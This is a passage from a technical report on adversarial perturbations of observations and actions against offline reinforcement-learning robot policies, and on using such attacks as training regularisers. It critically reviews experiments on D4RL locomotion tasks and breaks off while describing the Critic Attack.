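# Adversarial attacks on offline reinforcement-learning policies, and adversarial defences used as training regularisers

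## Offline reinforcement learning and attacks on what a policy observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. In the usual online form, the agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn to act well using only a fixed log of past behaviour, produced by another controller or a group of people. This approach is most attractive in fields like robotics and health care, where an untrained agent's experiments can break equipment or hurt patients.

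Once in use, the resulting policy acts on live observations, which contain sensor errors and which an attacker may alter. An adversarial attack on observations is a small change to them, computed to make the policy act badly, that leaves the world itself unchanged. A defender can run the same attack during training and add a penalty to the training loss for how much a network's output changes under it. This report calls that penalty an adversarial regulariser.

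### Learning from a fixed dataset

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, and the action is a list of joint torques.

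A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. The Q-function gives the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

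Most offline algorithms train two neural networks side by side. The actor $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and the critic $Q_\phi$ estimates the Q-function. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, summarise the common procedure as a loop over small random batches of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset $D$. In the policy evaluation step, the critic moves towards a target made of the logged reward plus its own estimate for the next state:

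$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\phi'}(s', \pi_\theta(s')), \qquad \min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_\phi(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $\phi'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic's parameters, which keeps the target from shifting too fast. The policy improvement step then updates the actor to maximise $\mathbb{E}_D[Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))]$, the critic's average value estimate for the actor's actions. The loop then repeats with a new batch.

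Everything in the target $y$ comes from the log except the action $\pi_\theta(s')$, which comes from the current actor. The people or programs that filled the log may never have tried that action.

### Extrapolation error and two ways to contain it

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error, in which the critic assigns unrealistic values to out-of-distribution (OOD) state-action pairs, those the dataset does not cover. Missing data is the most obvious cause. Even where data exists, a finite sample can misrepresent next-state probabilities, and the training loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, not how often the new policy would encounter it.

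The demonstration used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm built for online use. DDPG agents learned without interacting with the simulator from three kinds of data: the full record of another agent's million training steps with heavy exploration noise, the growing record of an agent learning at the same time, and a million transitions from a trained expert. In the second case, both agents learned by the same algorithm from identical data, but the one that did not control the robot did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Expert data did not help either, because the agent soon drifted to non-expert actions whose value its critic overestimated.

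An online agent recovers from this kind of error. If the critic overrates an unfamiliar action, the agent tries it, gets a lower reward than expected, and lowers the estimate. An offline agent cannot correct its estimates this way. Policy improvement makes the error worse because it favours actions with high estimates, and so tends to select those whose estimates are too high.

One family of remedies keeps the policy's actions close to those in the log. BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), proposed by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to produce actions similar to those logged for a given state. The policy draws $n$ candidates from this model, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$ with a second network, and takes the one with the highest value under the critic. BCQ is close to plain imitation when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and approaches unrestricted Q-learning as $n$ and $\Phi$ grow.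 It also trains two critics and gives the lower estimate more weight in the target, which discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

TD3+BC gets a similar effect with far less machinery. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, and added a behaviour-cloning term, that is, a penalty on the distance between the actor's action and the logged one. They state the objective as a maximisation. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

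$$L_{\text{actor}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[-\lambda\, Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s)) + \|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|_2^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|Q_\phi(s_i,a_i)|}.$$

The sum in $\lambda$ runs over the batch, and the optimiser treats $\lambda$ as a constant. Dividing by the average absolute value of the critic's estimates cancels the scale of the rewards. If that average is 250, then $\lambda = 0.01$ at the default $\alpha = 2.5$, and the Q-term has a typical size of 2.5. The imitation term, with actions between −1 and 1, can reach 4 in each coordinate. Without the division, the Q-term would overwhelm the imitation term on tasks with large rewards. Fujimoto and Gu found little difference between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$, but worse performance on some tasks at $\alpha=1$ (nearer imitation) and $\alpha=4$ (nearer ordinary reinforcement learning).

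Their only other change was to normalise the states by subtracting each feature's mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Over fifteen benchmark datasets, TD3+BC reached a total score of 979.3, against 974.6 for the best rival in their comparison. It trained in 39 minutes, while that rival's published code needed more than two hours. Its simplicity also makes it convenient for robustness research, since a new penalty can be added directly to the loss above.

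The other family of remedies leaves the actor freer and makes the critic pessimistic, meaning that it deliberately assigns low values to OOD actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does so with an extra term in the critic's loss:

$$\min_\phi\ \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_\phi(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_\phi(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q_\phi(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

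Minimising the bracket pushes down the values of actions the policy would choose and pushes up those of logged actions. Where the two sets of actions coincide, the terms cancel. (*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) gives the two expectations in the opposite order, which would reward overestimation, but its explanation fits the order given here.) The original paper, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), proves that the policy's estimated value in each state is then no higher than its true value, provided that the policy changes slowly enough between updates. The guarantee applies to the value averaged over the policy's own actions, so the estimate for an individual action can still be too high.

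Ensembles of critics can also produce pessimism. SAC-N trains $N$ critics from different random starting points and uses the smallest of their estimates in the target. The critics disagree more where data is scarce, so taking the minimum lowers the target mainly there. SAC-N can need many networks, because critics trained on the same log can extrapolate in similar ways, and then even a fairly large ensemble adds little pessimism. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term that rewards diversity among the critics. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that on Hopper datasets SAC-N needs 200 to 500 critics, while EDAC performs marginally better with fewer than 50.

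All these methods were designed to handle a mismatch in actions. The TD3+BC loss, for instance, depends on the actor's output only at logged states and has no term for its output at slightly different states. Offline training may not need such a term as long as the observations stay accurate.

### A false observation of a true state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the attacked situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a true state $s_t$. An adversary replaces the policy's view of it with $\tilde s_t$, and the rest follows as before:

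$$\tilde s_t \in B(s_t,\epsilon)=\{\tilde s: \|\tilde s - s_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}, \qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s_t), \qquad r_t = r(s_t,a_t), \qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot|s_t,a_t).$$

The attacker perturbs only the policy's input. The reward and the next state depend on the true state and the action taken, so the attacker can do harm only by making the policy choose a bad action. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. An error in the coordinates does not move the car, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall. Each bad action also changes the true state for the next decision, so small mistakes can accumulate.

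The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the change to each coordinate of the observation, and the attacker may change all coordinates by the full amount at once. Experiments usually apply the limit to normalised observations. With the normalisation of TD3+BC, $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows each feature to shift by up to one twentieth of its standard deviation in the dataset. Whether a shift of that size is a plausible sensor error depends on the sensor.

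Two related models do not describe attacks on a policy's observations. In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary can change the transitions, as when a robot turns out heavier than expected, but the agent still sees the true state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent's observations are imperfect but follow fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker chooses the worst observations for the particular policy.

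Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed policy's value under the worst possible adversary satisfies a recursion like the one behind ordinary policy evaluation, with a minimum over the allowed $\tilde s$ at each state. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. In their three-state example, the ordinary optimal policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An adversary that presents the first state as the second, and the other two as the first, makes every choice wrong, so the policy earns nothing. A policy that picks actions at random ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot affect it and it still earns some reward. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one, but this does not hold under attack, and there may be no policy that is best in every state at once. The paper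 instead bounds how much value a policy loses under attack, in terms of how much its action distribution shifts under perturbation.

The damage a real attacker could do depends on their access to the policy's networks. A white-box attacker has the networks' parameters and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and must work from the policy's behaviour, or build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. An attacker may also have only some of the networks. The critic is used only in training, so someone who steals a deployed controller may get only the actor. Some attacks need the critic because they steer the actor towards actions that the critic rates low, while others need only the actor and push its output as far as possible from the normal one. Researchers commonly use white-box attacks to evaluate defences, because a defence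 that relies on the attacker not knowing the parameters may fail if they leak.

Data poisoning is a separate threat from attacks on observations. A poisoner alters transitions or rewards in the log before training, so the policy learns the wrong behaviour. An observation attacker corrupts the inputs of a trained policy at test time, without changing the log or the policy's parameters. Filtering suspicious records out of the log therefore doesn't protect against observation attacks, and a policy that is smooth in its inputs may still have learned from poisoned data. Generating perturbed states during training as a defence isn't poisoning, because those examples are meant to make the policy steadier.

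Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Atari games in 2017 and showed that small perturbations can defeat deep policies. Kos and Song, and Lin and colleagues, published related attacks the same year. All of this work was in online reinforcement learning. Attacks on continuous control, the setting of simulated robots, followed in 2018.

### Searching for a damaging perturbation

An attacker needs a measure of damage $L(\tilde s)$ and a way to search the allowed set $B(s,\epsilon)$ for an altered observation $\tilde s$ that maximises it. Trying every point is impractical. For example, the observation of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, has 17 coordinates, so trying only ten values for each would mean testing $10^{17}$ combinations at every time step.

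Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input while the network's parameters stay fixed. It starts at or near the true observation and repeats

$$\tilde s^{\,k+1} = \Pi_{B(s,\epsilon)}\Big(\tilde s^{\,k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde s} L(\tilde s^{\,k})\big)\Big).$$

Each coordinate moves by the step size $\eta$ in whichever direction raises $L$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any coordinate outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. The method is called descent because raising $L$ is equivalent to descending on $-L$. Nguyen and colleagues use five steps of size 0.01 with $\epsilon = 0.05$, so a coordinate that starts at its true value and keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of its range on the fifth step.

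The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) searches in a single step, $\tilde s = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L(s))$. This would maximise $L$ exactly if $L$ were linear over the allowed set. A linear example also shows why a calculated perturbation changes the output much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 17 inputs, all with weights of +1 or −1. Shifting every input by 0.05 in the direction of its weight moves the output by 0.85. If the signs of the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and typically move the output by about 0.2. Real networks are nonlinear, so one long step along the initial gradient can miss the worst perturbation. PGD is the stronger test because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

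PGD can miss a damaging perturbation even when one exists. Some attacks measure damage as the distance between the actor's perturbed and unperturbed outputs. At $\tilde s = s$ this distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and a search that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the gradient steps (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), and starting from a random point inside the allowed set also works. The search can also stop at a local maximum, so a failed attack may only mean that the search was too weak. One partial check is to give the attacker more steps. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents, the rewards fell no further.

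### The D4RL benchmark and its scores

Nearly all experiments on this subject use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulators assembled to give offline algorithms a common test. A policy trains only on a dataset and then runs in the simulator, which is when test-time attacks occur. The robustness literature concentrates on three locomotion tasks. Hopper has one leg and must hop forward without falling, Walker2d must walk on two, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still includes all three, and the *Minari* (2026) library distributes a D4RL collection of 31 datasets.

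Each task comes with several datasets, which differ in who produced the behaviour:

| Dataset | Source of the transitions | Size in the original release |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything the medium policy met while it was learning | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts | 2 million |
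| expert | a fully trained policy | not in the original size table |

These differences matter for robustness because an expert dataset covers only a narrow band of good states, and a perturbed observation may easily fall outside it. A medium-replay dataset is smaller and of lower quality, but it includes a learning agent's mistakes and so covers a wider range of states.

Raw returns differ greatly between the robots, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

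$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

On the normalised scale, 0 is the average return of uniformly random actions and 100 is that of an expert, which for these tasks is an agent trained online. For example, plain behaviour cloning on Hopper's medium dataset earned a return of 923.5. The expert return is 3234.3, and the random return, inferred from the published figures, is about −20, so the score is $100 \times 943.5/3254.3$, or 29.0. Scores can exceed 100, as with TD3+BC's 112.2 on Hopper's medium-expert data. The conversion can also be used to check published tables. Fu and colleagues' raw returns for CQL on the medium datasets convert to 79.2 for Hopper and 58.0 for Walker2d, but their table of normalised scores lists 58.0 for Hopper and 79.2 for Walker2d.

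Success on these tasks needs cautious interpretation. Fu and colleagues built D4RL because they thought data from partly trained agents was too easy and too unlike real logs. They kept the locomotion tasks for consistency with earlier work but had higher hopes for the maze, kitchen and driving tasks, which robustness studies have used much less. They also designated some tasks for tuning and reserved others, including Hopper, for final evaluation. Fujimoto and Gu found no mention of such a split for either of the two leading algorithms they examined.

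The last step of the protocol is combining runs. Results in reinforcement learning vary with the random seed, and Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline also varies greatly between episodes. With five seeds, one collapsed run can lower the mean substantially. The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. For eight runs scoring 20, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80 and 82, the ordinary mean is 69 and the IQM is 75. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the IQM because it gives steadier comparisons from few runs. In a study of robustness, though, the discarded runs may be the interesting ones. A defence that fails completely on one seed in eight can have the same IQM as one that never fails. If the IQM pools runs from easy and hard datasets, trimming can also remove most of the runs from one dataset.

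## Why policies trained offline are fragile: CQL on Walker2d and a comparison with online training

An offline policy can earn a high return with accurate observations but lose much of it when each observation is off by a small fraction of a standard deviation. Researchers have offered at least four explanations, which imply different remedies. If the networks' outputs change too sharply with their inputs, a penalty on sensitivity should help. If the dataset covers too few states, the policy needs more varied data. If the main problem is that the agent cannot interact with the environment during training, no penalty will fully substitute for time in the simulator.

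### Four proposed causes

Training fits a network's output to targets at the logged states but leaves it largely unconstrained between them, so a network can fit every logged example well and still change its output sharply when a state is slightly perturbed. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise this cause most, because the actor and the critic are both deep networks, which are sensitive to small input changes. However, online algorithms use the same kind of network, and the attacks of 2017 had already defeated online agents. This sensitivity can explain why an offline policy is fragile, but it can explain a gap between offline and online policies only if offline training makes the networks more sensitive.

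Narrow coverage is a separate problem. The log may contain nothing close to the perturbed observation, so the actor has to extrapolate. This can happen even at a small $\epsilon$, because a walking robot's joint angles and velocities are correlated, so its states fill only a thin part of the 17-dimensional space. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations leaves each coordinate well inside its usual range, but the robot may never have produced that combination. There is some evidence for this from fluid control. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) reports that policies trained offline with one arrangement of sensors typically do poorly when the sensors move slightly, and that training on varied arrangements makes them much more tolerant. A plain network also did worse than the paper's own design when the sensors moved, so the varied data may not explain all of the improvement.

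An offline agent also cannot visit the states where it errs and correct itself. Nguyen and colleagues mention that online policies can collect more data to correct their behaviour in the states an attack exploits. This plausibly helps an online agent recover from a bad action. If an attack tips the robot into an awkward posture, the agent has probably been in similar postures during training and practised getting out of them. Online training less plausibly helps with the false observation itself. When an online agent observes $\tilde s$ in ordinary training, the robot really is in $\tilde s$, and the agent learns the right action for that state. Under attack, the agent observes $\tilde s$ while the robot is in $s$, so the action that suits $\tilde s$ may be wrong.

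The last proposed cause is the pessimism of methods such as CQL. If the critic's estimates drop sharply where the data ends, a small step beyond the data can change which action has the highest estimate, and an actor trained on that critic may change its output just as abruptly. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) argue that conservatism can damage robustness in this way, and their first evidence is an experiment on CQL.

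### The CQL experiment

Yang and colleagues trained CQL on walker2d-medium-v2. They then searched for the perturbed observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most:

$$\tilde s = \arg\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big), \qquad D_J(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\big[D_{KL}(P\|Q)+D_{KL}(Q\|P)\big].$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first. The Jeffreys divergence $D_J$ averages both orders. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A shift of 0.1 in the mean action gives a divergence of 0.5 when $\sigma=0.1$ but 0.02 when $\sigma=0.5$, so the search favours states where the policy's action distribution is narrow. The search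 is a form of Actor Attack, since it needs only the actor.

Yang and colleagues first measured how the critic responds to perturbed states. They took 2,560 state-action pairs from the dataset, perturbed the normalised states with $\epsilon$ of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.14, and recorded the critic's estimate $Q(\tilde s,a)$ for the logged action. They then reduced the states to four dimensions with principal component analysis, plotted the estimates against one of the four and smoothed the plot with a moving average. The resulting curve moved further from the unperturbed one as $\epsilon$ grew. They also trained a variant, CQL-smooth, with an extra loss that penalises the difference between $Q(\tilde s,a)$ and $Q(s,a)$, and its curve was smoother.

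The plots are weaker evidence than they look. Even a correct critic would not be flat, because the true value of a walking robot's state drops quickly as it begins to topple. The plots compare CQL with CQL-smooth but not with the true returns, so it is unclear how much of CQL's variation is error. A steep critic also need not produce an unstable actor. Adding any function of the state alone, $h(s)$, to the critic gives $Q(s,a)+h(s)$, which can be arbitrarily steep in $s$ but ranks the actions in each state exactly as before, so an actor trained to choose the highest-rated action would behave the same. The actor becomes unstable only if the ranking of actions changes between neighbouring states, and a plot of $Q(\tilde s,a)$ at a fixed logged action cannot distinguish such changes from variation that leaves the ranking intact.

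In a second, more direct measurement, Yang and colleagues ran both versions in the simulator under attack at 100 evenly spaced values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.15. The return of ordinary CQL dropped substantially even at small perturbations, while CQL-smooth held up much better, especially at larger ones. Changing the training loss changed the robustness, which is good evidence that sensitivity to the input contributes to the failure.

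An improvement from the smoothing loss doesn't show whether the policy is fragile because the network is too steep or because the data covers too few states. The loss gives the critic a target at $\tilde s$, a state that may be absent from the log. This both flattens the network and adds training targets near each data point, so we would expect an improvement under either explanation. One way to separate them would be to compare attacks that stay among states the robot can reach with equally large attacks that leave them.

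Results with other algorithms also suggest that steepness does not fully explain the fragility. Yang and colleagues added smoothing to EDAC, which uses a diversified ensemble of critics, and to implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm whose critic evaluates only logged actions. With IQL, smoothing helped slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah. With EDAC on Walker2d, it helped a little at $\epsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.3 but lowered performance under attack overall. If steep networks were the main cause in every case, smoothing should help more consistently.

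The experiment does not test the role of pessimism, because Yang and colleagues compare CQL with a smoothed CQL, and both have the conservative term. A test would vary the weight $\beta$ on that term and keep the rest of the algorithm fixed. Some of their other evidence suggests that pessimism can improve robustness, since removing the extra pessimism about perturbed states from their own method on Walker2d reduced robustness more than removing either of its smoothing terms. Pessimism may do harm when it applies only at logged states and help when it extends to the states around them, but nobody has shown this for CQL.

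The experiment has no online agent, so it also cannot test whether the lack of online practice makes the policy fragile. A SAC policy trained in the simulator might have lost just as much return at the same $\epsilon$.

### Offline and online policies with faulty joints

A comparison that does include online agents came in December 2024. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tested three offline algorithms (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) and three online ones (PPO, SAC and TD3) on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints. They perturbed the actions and left the observations accurate. Each joint receives

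$$a'_t = a_t + \delta\odot a_t, \qquad \delta_j\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The vector $\delta$ stays the same for a whole episode, so it acts like a mechanical fault: with $\delta_j=-0.3$, joint $j$ delivers 70% of the commanded torque throughout. The budget was 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant.

In the random condition, $\delta$ comes from a uniform distribution. In the adversarial condition, it comes from differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate faults (45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah, 120 for Ant) and forms new ones by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to the most damaging one so far. The search mixes coordinates of old and new candidates, clips the result to the budget, and keeps a new candidate if it lowers the average return at least as much as the old one. After 30 generations,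 this produces a fault tailored to that policy. The method needs no gradients but many simulator episodes.

The table gives raw returns, averaged over the three algorithms in each group and over 1,000 test episodes per algorithm. The last column is the adversarial return as a share of the normal one.

| Robot | Training | Normal | Random fault | Adversarial fault | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
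| Hopper | offline, expert data | 2533 | 1624 | 376 | 15% |
| | offline, medium-expert | 2289 | 1359 | 462 | 20% |
| | offline, medium | 1733 | 1389 | 649 | 37% |
| | online | 3039 | 2036 | 426 | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | offline, expert data | 10814 | 7756 | 595 | 6% |
| | offline, medium-expert | 9756 | 7439 | 1817 | 19% |
| | offline, medium | 5536 | 5103 | 3281 | 59% |
| | online | 7187 | 5997 | 4180 | 58% |
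| Ant | offline, expert data | 4467 | 3090 | −1280 | below zero |
| | offline, medium-expert | 4323 | 3483 | 1459 | 34% |
| | offline, medium | 3980 | 3247 | 1711 | 43% |
| | online | 5641 | 4183 | 1427 | 25% |

(For Hopper with medium-expert data, Ayabe and colleagues print averages of 1262 and 700 under the two kinds of fault. Their rows for the individual algorithms average to 1359 and 462, the figures used here.)

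Their main comparison is between the expert-data rows and the online rows. On HalfCheetah the offline policies start far ahead of the online ones but end far behind them. On Ant all three offline algorithms finish between −1129 and −1503, while all three online ones stay positive. Ant's reward adds forward speed and a bonus of 1 for every step, and subtracts penalties for torque and contact forces. A robot that fell over at once would score close to zero, so an average of −1280 over at most 1,000 steps means the robot typically stayed up and kept losing reward, either by moving backwards or by applying torque without making progress.

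Ayabe and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes mainly from the offline setting, which gives the policy no feedback on the outcomes of its actions. They also state that offline methods are significantly more vulnerable to random faults as well as adversarial ones, but the table gives less support for the claim about random faults. Under those faults, the offline policies trained on expert data keep 64% to 72% of their normal return and the online policies keep 67% to 83%, and on HalfCheetah the offline average is still higher. Hopper shows no meaningful gap under adversarial faults either, because every offline policy trained on expert data and every online policy ends with a return between 282 and 487.

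### Dataset, algorithm and starting return

The paper's results with other datasets are the strongest evidence against its conclusion. Like the policies trained on expert data, those trained on medium data learn offline, yet on HalfCheetah they keep 59% of their return, about the same as the online policies. On Hopper and Ant they keep a larger share than the online policies and also earn a higher return under the adversarial fault. If offline training itself made policies more fragile than online training does, the difference should not disappear when the dataset changes.

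The same pattern appears in the most closely matched pair of algorithms, TD3 and TD3+BC. TD3+BC adds an imitation term and state normalisation to TD3, and Ayabe and colleagues used the same values for the hyperparameters the two share. On HalfCheetah, online TD3 kept 52% of its return, while TD3+BC kept 10% when trained on expert data and 62% when trained on medium data. Medium-trained TD3+BC also kept more than online TD3 on Ant (29% versus 13%) and Hopper (38% versus 14%).

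The online algorithms also differ from one another. PPO kept 88% of its return on HalfCheetah and 47% on Ant, while SAC kept 37% and 16%. PPO's networks had 64 units per layer and those of SAC and TD3 had 256, so even this difference may not come from the learning rule. Without PPO, the share of return kept by the online group drops from 58% to 44% on HalfCheetah and from 25% to 14% on Ant. A gap between the online group and the expert-trained policies remains, but its size depends heavily on which online algorithms are included.

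Starting return explains part of the HalfCheetah result. Before the attack, the expert-trained policies earn about one and a half times the return of the online ones, and a faster gait probably has less margin for a weak joint. Starting return can't explain the whole result, because IQL trained on medium-expert data starts at 6974, almost level with online TD3 at 7076, but falls to 2044, while TD3 falls to 3713. On Ant, starting return explains very little. Without a fault, BCQ earns 4511 when trained on expert data and 4219 when trained on medium data, but under the adversarial fault it earns −1129 and 2597 respectively.

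Coverage fits these numbers better, and Ayabe and colleagues also favour this explanation. They grouped the state-action pairs of the expert and medium datasets into 100 clusters and checked how evenly each dataset filled them. The medium data was spread more evenly on HalfCheetah and Ant, where it also improved robustness most. On Hopper the two datasets were almost equally spread, yet the adversarial return still rose from 376 to 649 with medium data, so something besides coverage must have contributed.

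One possible cause of the fragility is the behaviour being copied. Offline methods stay close to the logged actions, so if the expert's gait depends on full torque at every joint, a faithful copy will depend on it too. D4RL's experts were trained online, so applying the same search to the expert policy that generated the log would test this explanation. If the expert collapses as badly as the offline policies, the weakness lies in the gait, and offline training reproduced it. Ayabe and colleagues compare the offline policies with online policies that they trained separately, which leaves this possibility open.

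The Ant result also depends on the strength of the fault. Ayabe and colleagues chose $\epsilon=0.5$ after seeing that the expert-trained offline policies had negative returns at that strength. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the same policies averaged 1689 under the adversarial fault, or 38% of their normal return. The paper gives no online figures for $\epsilon=0.3$, so it is unknown whether the gap between offline and online policies would also appear there.

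### What carries over to observation attacks

A robot with a faulty joint executes $(1+\delta)\odot\pi(s)$, while a robot given a false observation executes $\pi(\tilde s)$. An actor whose output never changed with its input would be immune to false observations but still fully exposed to joint faults. Vulnerability to joint faults therefore doesn't show how steep a network is, so the comparison of offline and online policies provides no evidence on whether offline training makes networks steeper, the only cause of fragility that the CQL experiment supports.

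The lack of practice also matters less for observation attacks, as another experiment by Ayabe and colleagues helps to show. They tried to make the offline policies more robust by applying faults to the actions in the expert dataset. Random faults changed little, but adversarial faults made the policies perform far worse even without faults at test time. On HalfCheetah, the average normal return fell from 10814 to 857. The altered records paired a new action with the reward and next state that had followed the old one, so the policies learned from incorrect outcomes. Collecting correct records would have required new runs with the faulty joints.

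A defender against observation attacks doesn't face this obstacle, because a logged transition remains correct when only the policy's view of the state changes. Perturbing the observation and keeping the logged action as the target gives a valid training example without using the simulator, as long as $\epsilon$ is small enough that states needing different actions are not confused. Ayabe and colleagues claim that robustness to actuator faults seems to require online feedback. They may well be right, but that gives no reason to expect the same of sensor errors.

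The difficulty of recovering from a bad action does carry over. Whether a false observation or a weak joint caused the action, the robot ends up in a true state off its usual path, and a policy that has learned from a narrow band of good states may not recover. Results from Nguyen and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Under their Actor Attack at $\epsilon=0.05$ on HalfCheetah, the normalised score of TD3+BC trained on medium-expert data dropped from 91.9 to 32.2. This was below the score of TD3+BC trained on the more varied medium-replay data, which dropped only from 43.2 to 37.6. On Hopper the difference was in the same direction but smaller, with losses of 17% and 5%, and on Walker2d the attack had little effect on either mean. The algorithm also matters. Pooled over three Walker2d datasets, the attack lowered TD3+BC's score by 5%, BCQ's by 16% and CQL's by 23%, though all three learned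 offline from the same logs.

No published study seems to have run the same observation attack on matched offline and online policies. Yang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues attacked only offline policies. *DR-SAC* (2025) adds random noise to the observed states of several offline algorithms, including CQL, but compares only offline methods. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) studies online training and omits a comparison with offline methods, citing their different settings and assumptions. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) restates that offline policies are more vulnerable, again for action perturbations.

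The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Fujimoto and colleagues' early work on extrapolation error already used the right design, with one agent controlling the robot while another learns from the same recorded data. Here, TD3 would be the first agent and TD3+BC the second. The experiment would compare checkpoints with similar clean returns, normalise their observations in the same way, and attack both actors with the same search at the same $\epsilon$. Any remaining difference could still come from the imitation term in TD3+BC, so the experiment would also need a version of TD3+BC trained online.

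## Four attacks on TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ

A policy that survives one observation attack may fail under another with the same budget, because attacks differ in their objectives and in how thoroughly they search. Nguyen and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) compared four attacks on offline policies. They trained TD3+BC on the expert, medium-expert and medium-replay datasets of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and trained CQL and BCQ on the three Walker2d datasets. They used five seeds and 500,000 training iterations for each combination of algorithm and dataset, and the actors and critics had two hidden layers of 256 units. They first attacked the undefended policies, then tested defences on TD3+BC.

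### What each attack tries to achieve

The Random Attack adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ to every coordinate of the observation. It needs no access to the policy's networks and serves as a baseline, since a calculated attack that does no more harm than random noise has exposed no weakness beyond sensitivity to noise.

The Actor Attack searches for the perturbed observation that changes the policy's output the most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions with and without the perturbation. If the policy outputs a Gaussian distribution with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the attack maximises $d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two mean actions. For a deterministic actor like that of TD3+BC, it maximises the squared distance between the two actions. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attack from Zhang and colleagues,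 who derived it from their bound on how much value a policy can lose. The bound implies that serious damage requires a sizeable change of action, but such a change can still be harmless, for instance if it affects a joint that bears no load at that moment.

The Critic Attack uses the critic to tell harmful changes from harmless ones:

$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{\tilde s\in B(s,\epsilon)}Q_\phi\big(s,\pi_\theta(\tilde s)\big).$$

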